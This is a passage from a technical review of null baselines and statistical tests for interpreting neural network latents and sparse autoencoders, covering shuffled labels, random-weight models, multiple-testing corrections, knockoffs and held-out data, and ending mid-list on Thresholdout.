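An easy mistake is to shuffle the labels only for latent 7. About 25 of the 999 shuffles would then reach 0.50, giving $p=0.026$, which doesn't account for the search for the best latent. A researcher who tests this way at the 5% level will find a "brightness latent" in 40% of networks that have none. In the code, the only difference is whether the line that picks the best latent is inside the shuffling loop or before it.

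Shuffling the labels leaves the table of latent values intact, so the test accounts for overlap between latents. If the ten latents are five pairs of copies, the p-value comes out near 0.12 even if nobody has noticed the copies. Shuffling each latent's values separately would lose this overlap. Shuffling the labels also works for rarely firing latents like those in the cat example, because perfect correlations occur by chance in the shuffles too. With several factors, the researcher should keep each image's labels together, so that brightness and contrast stay as closely related as they are in the data.

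Comparing different definitions of the score takes one more step, because a correlation and an $R^2$ are on different scales. For each definition, the researcher ranks the real score together with the shuffled ones. The researcher then takes each dataset's best rank across all the definitions and compares the real dataset's best rank with those of the shuffled datasets. This works only for choices that can be written as rules. It doesn't work for the researcher Gelman and Loken describe, who computes one score but would have computed another if the data had looked different, because that researcher has no rule to apply to the shuffled data.

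### What each null tests

Shuffling labels is one way to remove a relation. Others change the network.

| Null | What stays the same | What a score above it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the network and its latents | latents and factor are related in these data |
| Random directions | the information in the layer | single latents line up with the factor |
| Untrained weights | the architecture and the inputs | training produced the match |
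| Partly trained checkpoint | the earlier part of training | the match grew later in training |
| Retrained copies | the whole training recipe | a difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs |

To get a baseline for random directions, the researcher can rotate the latent space at random. Rotation can change the best-match score a lot, but it leaves the $R^2$ of a least-squares probe the same, because any weighted sum of the original latents is also a weighted sum of the rotated ones. This null is therefore suitable for testing whether brightness has a latent of its own, but useless for testing whether the layer contains brightness.

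Untrained networks can score well because their inputs already carry much of the information. Language models with random weights are a well-known example. Researchers can narrow the test by randomising only some layers. For example, keeping a language model's word vectors and randomising the layers above them shows whether those layers add any information beyond what is in the word vectors.

Retrained copies don't remove the relation. If training reliably produces a brightness latent, every copy will have one, and the original will not stand out from them. Retrained copies are a better baseline for claims about a difference, such as the claim that further training changed a model's latents.

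*Dead Salmons* recommends that papers state which null they used. Most of these nulls take little compute, because shuffles and rotations reuse stored activations and a randomised network needs no training.

### When shuffled labels are too easy to beat

Shuffling assumes that every arrangement of the labels was as likely as the real one. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, describe a case where this assumption fails completely. They studied small networks that solve equations for heat flow, waves and similar processes. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution at that point. They recorded the last hidden layer at 20,000 points on a grid and trained an SAE with 512 latents on it. They then correlated the latents with physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution, at 4,000 held-out points. They computed the quantities from independent solutions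 of the equations, because anything computed from a network's own output would automatically correlate with its last layer.

Both the latents and the physical quantities change smoothly across the grid. Shuffling a quantity across grid points turns a smooth picture into static, which no smooth latent can match. Over 4,000 points, correlations with static have a standard deviation of only 0.016, so a correlation of 0.1 is already six standard deviations from zero. Every quantity passed the shuffling test by more than five standard deviations. (The 4,000 points have a much smaller effective sample size.)

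For a stricter null, Patil and colleagues took five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations, gave each its own SAE, and ran the same search on all of them. To pass, a network trained on the equation being studied had to score above the 95th percentile of these 20 null networks. The best latent passed for 13 of 25 quantities, and a linear probe passed for 16. With only 20 null networks, that percentile depends on the one or two highest scores, so the counts are a little uncertain.

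For the heat equation, one latent had a correlation of 0.80 with the curvature of the solution, but the null networks did just as well. The solution is a smooth bump, which latents in almost any network can follow. None of the three heat quantities passed, even though the network had solved the equation to within 0.1%. Beating the null networks doesn't show that a network has learned its task either, since four of the 13 passes came from networks that had failed to solve the equation for a fast-moving wave, with a relative error of 98%.

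The team then wrote down five predictions, trained networks on three new equations, and required probes to beat the null by at least 0.05. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual checks passed. In one of the new equations, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an $R^2$ of 0.99, compared with 0.15 for the null networks. The best latents beat the null by less. Their correlations with the equations' terms were between 0.61 and 0.86, and the null levels were between 0.47 and 0.67. With 512 latents and 4,000 independent points, the highest correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.06, so the null level comes almost entirely from the smoothness of the functions rather than the size of the search.

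Researchers can sometimes fix the shuffle by moving larger units. For example, if each of twenty documents has one sentiment label, they can shuffle the labels among the documents and leave the tokens within each document unchanged.

### How much the null varies

Researchers often report a *standardised score*, which is the distance between the real score and the average null score, divided by the null's standard deviation:

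$$z=\frac{\text{real score}-\text{average null score}}{\text{standard deviation of null scores}}.$$

A large $z$ can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how further training changes the inside of the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Before and after training, they found the 10,000 pairs of SAE latents in two layers that fired together most strongly, then measured how much the two sets differed on a scale from 0 to 1. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, the distance from the original model was 0.057 to 0.061. As a null, they repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds. Two such runs were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half the distance from the original.

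The fine-tuned models were about 18 standard deviations further from the original than from each other, but the null had only four reruns. If the original were just another run, each of the five models would be equally likely to be the one furthest from the rest, so the p-value can't be below 1/5, however large $z$ is. In general, $k$ runs can't give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues prove that using the six pairwise distances between the four runs doesn't lower this limit, because the pairs share runs.

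A direct comparison of two training methods gave a stronger result. All four runs of supervised fine-tuning moved the model further than any of the four runs of a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. If the methods were equivalent, the two groups would separate completely once in 35 times.

If a null hardly varies, standardising against it can turn a rounding difference into a large $z$. Chen and colleagues report scores in steps of 0.0001, so if the standard deviation were 0.00002, a difference of one step would give a $z$ of 5, although it might be only rounding. They standardise a score only if its standard deviation across seeds is larger than 0.0001. One of their measures, a cosine between two sets of connection strengths, did not meet this condition, so they report it only as a description.

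The null also has to come from the same computing setup as the real score. Rebuilding the same set of pairs on a different type of graphics processor changed the set about as much as a new seed did. In an earlier analysis that mixed processor types, the number of runs beyond the null seemed to rise with longer preference training, from none of four after 12 steps to two after 29 and four after 60. On a single type of processor the counts were three, one and three, and the team withdrew the claim.

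After light reinforcement learning, the model had improved at its task, but the measured change in the model was no larger than the differences between reruns. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that none occurred.

### Subtracting the chance level

Another option is to subtract the average null score from the real one. Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction* when they compared methods for finding signals shared by two datasets. Each method compresses both datasets to $d$ variables. The score is the square root of the sum of all $d^2$ squared correlations between the two sets of variables, divided by the number of shared signals the team had planted. It should run from 0 to 1, but two tables of random numbers could score above 1.

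The reason is simple to work out. Each squared chance correlation averages $1/(n-1)$, so with one planted signal the chance score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{n-1}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

With thirty variables and 300 examples, this is 1.73. That is consistent with the remark in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets* (Abdelaleem, 2024) that thirty variables can show nearly twice the correlation actually present.

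The chance score barely changed from one pair of random tables to the next, so a single number is enough to represent it. Abdelaleem and colleagues call subtracting this number practical but not the most rigorous approach, and it does overcorrect. Suppose a method recovers the planted signal perfectly in one of the thirty variables and the other 29 are noise. The squared correlations add up to about $1+3=4$, so the score is 2.0, and subtracting the chance score of 1.73 leaves 0.27 instead of 1. Subtracting the squared chance score before taking the root would give $\sqrt{4-3}=1$. The overcorrection may account for part of the drop in recovery that they found when they kept thirty variables.

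Subtracting the chance average suits a best-match score even less. The average chance maximum for ten latents and twenty images is 0.42. Subtracting it from latent 7's score of 0.50 leaves 0.08, which is not an estimate of the latent's true correlation. A latent with a true correlation of 0.95 would be the best match almost every time, so selection would barely raise its score, and subtracting 0.42 would make a nearly correct figure badly wrong. The difference also doesn't show how often chance would produce a score at least as high, which requires the whole set of null scores.

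### Nulls for whole explanations

Some explanations describe how every input to a model affects its output, so there is no single latent to test. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn such an explanation into a predictor. They add up the effects that the explanation gives for each feature's value, then compute the $R^2$ between the total and the model's real output on new data.

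One null shuffles the effects within each feature, which keeps their sizes but assigns them to the wrong values. The other replaces the effects with random numbers of similar size. With shuffled effects, the score fell from 0.70 to −0.65 for partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature, and from 0.80 to −0.42 for SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. Both shuffled scores are worse than always predicting the average output would give, because large effects assigned to the wrong values add errors. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of quality. The score for LIME, which produces flatter curves, fell less than the others, although its score with intact effects was the lowest.

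The explanations easily beat shuffled effects, but a control with no explanation was much harder to beat. Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's own predictions at each value of a feature and combined those averages instead. With fitted weights, this control scored 0.78 on average, only a few hundredths below partial dependence (0.81) and SHAP (0.82).

Null baselines can also test the scores themselves. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six quality metrics detected the damage. Two common metrics, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged explanation a better score than the intact one.

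### Claims about many latents at once

Researchers often want a list of latents related to a concept. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, treat interpretability in general as a multiple-testing problem, with one test for each candidate.

The *Bonferroni correction* is the simplest solution. With $m$ tests, a latent passes only if its p-value is at most $0.05/m$, which keeps the probability of even one false entry at or below 5%. For ten latents the limit is 0.005, so latent 7 fails with its p-value of 0.025. Multiplying that p-value by ten gives 0.25, close to the 0.22 from shuffling. The correction needs no assumption about how the latents are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap. *Holm's correction*, which Selbæk and Hammer apply to their six comparisons between methods, is slightly less strict. It compares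 the smallest p-value with $0.05/6$, the next with $0.05/5$, and so on, and stops at the first failure.

With 131,072 latents, the Bonferroni limit is about 0.0000004. Computing a p-value that small for any latent by shuffling would take more than 2.6 million shuffles. Recording the highest score across all latents in each shuffle avoids this, because the same 999 maxima can be used to test every latent. Any latent that scores above their 95th percentile can go on the list.

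Bonferroni guards against a single mistake, and a researcher with a long list may accept a few. The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false entries among those on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level $q$:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th smallest with $iq/m$.
3. Find the largest $i$ that passes.
4. Report that latent and every latent with a smaller p-value.

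Suppose ten latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.011, 0.014, 0.019, 0.024 and five values above 0.2. With $q=0.05$, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. The fifth p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the procedure selects the first five latents, including the second, whose p-value of 0.011 is above its limit of 0.010. A Bonferroni correction would keep only the first.

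Burns and colleagues note that the guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. For any other dependence, they point to the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which divides $q$ by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, or 2.9 for ten latents and 12.4 for 131,072.

### Knockoffs

The procedures above test each latent separately, so a latent can make the list only because it overlaps with another that really tracks the concept. *Model-X knockoffs* test whether a latent adds information beyond all the others. The method gives each latent an artificial competitor:

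1. For each latent, create a *knockoff*, a fake latent that has the same relationships with the other latents as the original. Construct it without using the labels.
2. Fit one model that predicts the labels from the originals and the knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, compute $W_j$, the absolute weight of the original minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ at which

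$$\frac{1+\text{number of latents with }W_j\le -t}{\text{number of latents with }W_j\ge t}\le q.$$

5. Report the latents with $W_j\ge t$.

A latent that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of latents that lose by at least $t$ estimates how many useless ones win by at least $t$. Burns and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on the signs of $W_j$ for useless latents behaving like independent coin flips. Because of the added 1, a list at $q=0.1$ must contain either no latents or at least ten, so the method is of little use in the running example.

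Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to SAE latents. The study used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because constructing the knockoffs requires more examples than latents. At $q=0.1$, the method selected 129 of the 512, or 25%.

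A latent can fail the test because the sample is too small, or because another latent carries the same information about sentiment, so the test can't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The paper also suggests researchers could report that at most 10% of these 129 are false, but the guarantee only limits the average share of false selections over many repetitions, and any particular list can be worse. As validation, the paper notes that the selected latents have $W_j$ values 5.4 times as large as the typical size among the rejected ones, but this is circular because the method selected them for having large values.

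The most serious doubt is whether the knockoffs resemble real latents closely enough. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and covariances as the latents. Real SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas Gaussian values can be negative and are almost never exactly zero. One of the three highest-ranked latents fired on only 5% of sentences. If this mismatch alone can make a model treat a latent and its knockoff differently, the signs are no longer coin flips and the 10% limit may not hold. One check would be to run the same code on shuffled labels, where it should select nothing at least 90% of the time.

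The labels also have to come from outside the model. Burns and colleagues explain that ordinary knockoffs fail when the target is the model's own output. A neural network's output depends at least slightly on every input feature, so the hypothesis that a feature is irrelevant is false for all of them before anyone collects data. Their alternative replaces a feature with plausible random values and tests whether the real output is unusually high compared with the resulting outputs.

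## What comparisons with untrained and random models have found

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports a null baseline that became famous in brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what the people were feeling.

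For each of the scan's 8,064 voxels, the team compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of $p<0.001$, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Noise alone should push about eight voxels past that threshold, and about 130 of the 130,000 voxels in a typical human scan. The team had also smoothed the images, as researchers usually do. Smoothing makes neighbouring voxels more alike, so false positives clump together and look like an active region. When the team corrected for the number of voxels, by either of two standard methods, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

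In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues repeated the exercise on BERT, a language model from 2018. They gave it random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, they averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and found the principal components of these averages (the directions in which they vary most). Some components correlated with the reviews' positive or negative labels at $p<0.05$, which requires a correlation of only about 0.11 with 300 sentences. They deliberately applied no correction and do not expect these correlations to remain significant after one.

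They also trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing. A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't rule out this result, because the probe's accuracy need not be due to chance. The random BERT received the reviews as input, whereas nothing from the photographs reached the salmon's brain. Random weights give each word an arbitrary but fixed vector, so the averages still depend on which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews.

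Méloux and colleagues used 1,000 review sentences to train probes on each layer of the ordinary trained BERT and of 100 copies with new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but their scores were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies at any layer. The gap widened in the later layers, so the lack of a significant difference may partly reflect low statistical power.

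For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. Méloux and colleagues point out that the other layers still contain the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the input) and remains after passing through random layers.

The last task used Pythia-160M, another small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained final layers did clearly better than the random ones, but a probe could already get most of their $R^2$ from the embeddings.

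### Random language models with trained SAEs

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual scores for SAEs depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
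|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Initial | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Re-randomised | noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | the same kind of noise |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | the same kind of noise | trained |
| Noise control | trained | fresh noise for every token |

The researchers trained every SAE normally. They took 100 random latents from each SAE and had a language model write an explanation of each latent. They then gave the model texts with certain tokens marked, and it judged from the explanation whether the marked tokens were ones that activated the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

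In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilds the activations were often similar for trained and randomised models.

The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If a share $p_i$ of it falls on token $i$, the entropy is

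$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which suggests that later latents respond to something more general than a particular word. In the randomised models it was lower and didn't rise. Many of their latents fired on one token or a handful, and "fires on the word *file*" is an easy explanation to write and to check.

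Why would a random network have tidy latents at all? Suppose a few active causes $z$, out of many possible ones, generate each input as $x=Dz+\text{noise}$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\,\text{noise},$$

which has the same form with the same sparse $z$. An SAE can therefore find in $Wx$ the structure that was already in $x$. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network can add sparsity. After word vectors had passed through one, SAEs could rebuild them with fewer active latents. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in full-size models.

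### Trained language models with partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They used activations from trained models, mainly layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Each of their baselines fixes one part of the SAE and trains the rest:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value.
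- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the random start stays at 0.8 or more.
- The *frozen encoder* fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds.

The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The causal test swaps latent values between two inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French.

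No single baseline achieved all three scores. These are the averages over three seeds for one type of SAE:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The headline result uses the probing score from the frozen decoder and the other two scores from the soft-frozen one. Choosing the best baseline separately for each measure makes the baselines look a little better than any single one is. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three seeds are too few to show that the scores are equal in the remaining comparisons.

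Which part was random also matters. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their good scores show that an encoder can learn useful firing patterns even when the decoder directions are poor. Only the frozen-encoder baseline tests random firing patterns. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. That share is surprisingly high for latents with untrained encoder weights, but it is far from matching the fully trained model.

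The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because each latent's direction can move toward a feature as long as it keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within that limit for any latent. This rules out an exact match, but a direction can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a feature at right angles to it, which gives a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. The typical cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature. Causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64, so the scores are insensitive to a large loss of alignment.

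The causal editing score averages two parts, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. A collapsed baseline on Llama 3 8B, which explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. In that model and in a later layer of Gemma, random SAEs come close to trained ones on causal editing because the trained ones barely do better than an edit that does nothing.

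Korznikov and colleagues also tested fully trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues based recovery on the cosine between a feature and its closest latent. Zhang's bound for that many random directions is 0.39, so the cutoff of 0.8 that they used in a companion test was too high for chance matches.

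They suspect that SAEs rely on small adjustments to random starting directions. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had hardly moved. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern in SAEs trained with little compute. Reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between directions from different seeds was within 1.5% of that expected from random directions. But SAEs can't all rely on such small adjustments. If every direction in two SAEs kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its own independent random start, directions aimed at the same feature would have a cosine below 0.5 with each other. Song and colleagues measured an average of 0.80 for one type of SAE.

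### Scores that fall for untrained SAEs

Some scores do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. They used image models and photographs that people had labelled for either bird features or everyday objects.

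Their *MATCHScore* treats each latent as on or off and finds the latent, or group of up to three latents, that best agrees with each label. It measures agreement by $F_1$, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of labelled images on which it fires. Even an uninformative latent can score above zero. For a concept present in a share $p$ of images, a latent that fires on every image scores $2p/(1+p)$, or 0.33 when $p$ is 0.2.

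Their *TAPAScore* checks the matched latents on pairs of images that differ in one respect. To make a pair, they used an image generator to change a bird's breast from plain to spotted, for example, or to remove an umbrella from a street scene. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the latents for the added attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one, then

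$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Latents that match a label only by chance shouldn't be expected to switch on when the attribute appears, so this score should be about zero for them.

| Score | What it measures | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | agreement with human labels | clear drop | clear drop |
| TAPAScore | response to a single changed attribute | near zero | near zero |
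| MS | similarity of the images that activate a latent | little change | little change |
| FMS | how well latents predict attributes | little change for birds, drop for objects | little change for birds, drop for objects |
| CKNNA | whether similar images stay close together | rises | drops |

CKNNA probably rises because random weights roughly preserve the distances between images, while training for sparsity distorts them. An untrained SAE may really be better at what CKNNA measures, which makes the score a poor measure of interpretability.

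Chance matches can still raise MATCHScore. Klotz and colleagues found that untrained SAEs score higher when they have more latents, as expected when there are more candidates to search. They therefore subtract the untrained score when comparing sizes. Even after this correction, one type of SAE matched the bird labels better as it grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply.

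These results don't contradict those of Korznikov and colleagues, because an untrained SAE is much easier to beat than one with a trained encoder. Klotz and colleagues tested the untrained SAE on a trained image model, so the drop shows that training the SAE matters. It doesn't show whether the image model learned the concepts or passed them on from the pixels.

### What a high score for a random model means

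Even if latent 7 belonged to an untrained network, its correlation of 0.50 with brightness could hold up on thousands of new images. Each latent in a random first layer is a random weighted sum of pixel values. Brightening an image raises all the pixels together, which changes the sum unless the weights happen to cancel. Latent 7 would then track brightness and the labels would be right, but training would have had nothing to do with it.

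A score could also be high for a random model because it is high for almost anything. MS seems to have this problem, since it hardly changed even for random activations. The score Heap and colleagues used doesn't seem to have it, since it fell to chance in their noise control. But that control was an easy test, because the network never received the real tokens and so no explanation based on the text could have worked.

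The same control helps show where the high scores came from. A trained model given meaningless inputs scored at chance, but a model with random weights scored about as well as a trained one when given real text. At least in the largest model, the structure measured by this score came mostly from the text, and the learned weights added little.

Structure that comes from the data can still be a real part of the network. A latent that fires on one word in a random transformer does detect that word, and later layers could use it. Heap and colleagues mention work by Zhong and Andreas in which transformers learned to carry out algorithms although only their embeddings were trained, so the fixed random layers were useful. "This latent detects the word *file*" can therefore be true of a random model, but it doesn't follow that the latent reveals something the model learned.

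The trained model can also have learned something even if the average scores are equal. Latents for single words are among the easiest to explain. If training replaces some of them with latents for irony or legal reasoning, the explanations get harder to write, and the average may stay the same or even fall. An average over 100 latents doesn't show whether this has happened, but the entropy measure suggests that it has.

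### Replies from defenders

The defenders' main evidence is an earlier test with the opposite result. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on one with random weights. According to Heap and colleagues, automated interpretability scores separated the two models well. Joseph Bloom has pointed out that the latents looked noticeably different, and that many from the random model fired on a single token.

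The two results may be compatible, since Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest model. Their SAEs had 64 latents per dimension, or 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest SAE had enough latents for several per token, while the smallest had too few for one each. This could explain why random models caught up with trained ones as model size increased, although nobody seems to have tested it by varying the number of latents far enough in one model.

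Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers considered the findings of Heap and colleagues valid but thought that the automated scoring procedure partly explained them, according to a summary of their replies in a comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* The commenter was also not very surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. That is a reasonable defence if the goal is to find patterns in text, but the criticism stands if the goal is to find out how the model works.

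The critics claim less than the comparison with a dead salmon suggests. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and cite a study of chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new type of SAE should train the three frozen baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately.

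One can also set aside the question of learning and judge latents by their usefulness, for example in editing a model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues are sympathetic to this view but reply that a test of usefulness also needs a null baseline. On Llama, for example, a collapsed SAE scored close to a fully trained one on causal editing.

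## Held-out data and definitions fixed in advance

A null baseline accounts for a search only if it repeats every choice the researcher made, and often nobody can list them all. Testing the result on new examples accounts for the search without requiring that list.

### One correlation on new examples

*Held-out data* are examples that the researcher used for none of the choices behind the reported score. In *sample splitting*, the researcher divides the labelled examples before computing any correlations, then proceeds like this:

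1. Search the first part freely, trying any latent, score or threshold.
2. Write down one latent, the sign of its correlation, one score and the threshold for passing.
3. Compute that score once on the held-out part.
4. Report it, whatever it is.

Suppose the search picks latent 7. The held-out images had no influence on this choice, so if latent 7 has nothing to do with brightness, its correlation on twenty held-out images will reach 0.50 in either direction only 2.5% of the time, compared with 22% for the best of ten. This chance would still be 2.5% if the researcher had searched 131,072 latents and tried 64 scores. Using held-out images also removes the selection bias, because the held-out correlation is on average almost exactly the latent's true correlation.

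The price is a smaller sample. If the true correlation is $\rho$, the probability that $n$ held-out examples give $p<0.05$ is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{n-3}\;\text{artanh}(\rho)-1.96\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$.

| Held-out images | True correlation 0.50 | True correlation 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 13% |
| 20 | 62% | 25% |
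| 29 | 80% | 35% |
| 85 | over 99% | 80% |

A test on twenty new images would therefore detect a true correlation of 0.50 about 62% of the time. Splitting the original twenty in half leaves ten images for the test, which lowers the detection rate to about 30%. Because the researcher has already fixed the sign of the correlation, a one-sided test is legitimate and raises these rates to about 73% and 42%. The right-hand column may be the better guide for planning, because the 0.50 came from a search and is probably too high.

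Halving the sample also makes it harder to find the right latent. If latent 7 has a true correlation of 0.50 and the other nine are unrelated, it will have the largest correlation in ten images only about 40% of the time. The chance of both finding and confirming it is about 12% with the two-sided test. Using all twenty images and the stricter threshold of 0.60 for the best of ten would detect it nearly 30% of the time. So if the only choice was among the ten latents, correcting for that choice uses the data better than splitting does. Splitting is worthwhile when there were other choices that nobody can count.

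A failure on twenty images is weak evidence that there is no relation. If the held-out correlation were 0.20, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.27 to 0.59, which includes both zero and the original 0.50.

### Leakage

*Leakage* is any influence of the held-out examples on the choices they are meant to test. One form is selecting latents using all the data and splitting it afterwards, as in the circular brain-imaging analysis. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues list subtler forms in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), such as changing the metric after seeing the test result or including a variable that reveals the answer.

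Only choices that depend on the held-out labels make an unrelated latent more likely to pass. A researcher can train an SAE on all the texts, or drop latents that never fire on any of them, because neither step uses the labels, though the SAE may represent those texts better than new ones. Dropping held-out images for which latent 7 predicts brightness badly does use the labels, so it makes latent 7 more likely to pass even if it is unrelated to brightness.

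When examples are dependent, information can leak between the two halves of a split even if the researcher does everything in the right order. Suppose the researcher holds out a random half of the tokens from the twenty documents of fifty tokens, where each document has one sentiment label. Nearly every document will have tokens in both halves. If the latents barely change within a document, each latent will have almost the same correlation in both halves, so the held-out half provides almost no independent check. The best of ten unrelated latents would reach 0.50 on the held-out tokens in about 22% of studies, about as often as with no split. A test that treated the 500 held-out tokens as independent would require a correlation of only 0.09 for significance, which the best of ten would almost always exceed.

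The researcher should instead hold out whole documents or whole trajectories. With a single long trajectory, the best option is to use two separate stretches and discard the steps between them. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by 10% with each further step, two steps must be at least 22 apart for their correlation to be below 0.1.

### Using held-out data more than once

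Reusing held-out data even once can inflate a score, as when a researcher whose latent fails on the held-out images tries another latent on the same images. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, and held out half the examples. A hypothetical analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 attributes pass this check by chance. The analyst then let 500 of them vote on each example's label and measured an accuracy of over 63% on the same held-out half, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

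Those attributes have an average correlation of only about 0.015 with the held-out labels, but the check selected attributes whose chance correlations all help the vote. Together, the correlations of 500 attributes shift the vote by about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough for 63% accuracy.

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose, *Thresholdout*, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst may ask it for averages, such as the share of examples that a classifier gets right. For each question, the program:

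1. computes the average on the first part and on the held-out part;
2. returns the first part's average if the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise;
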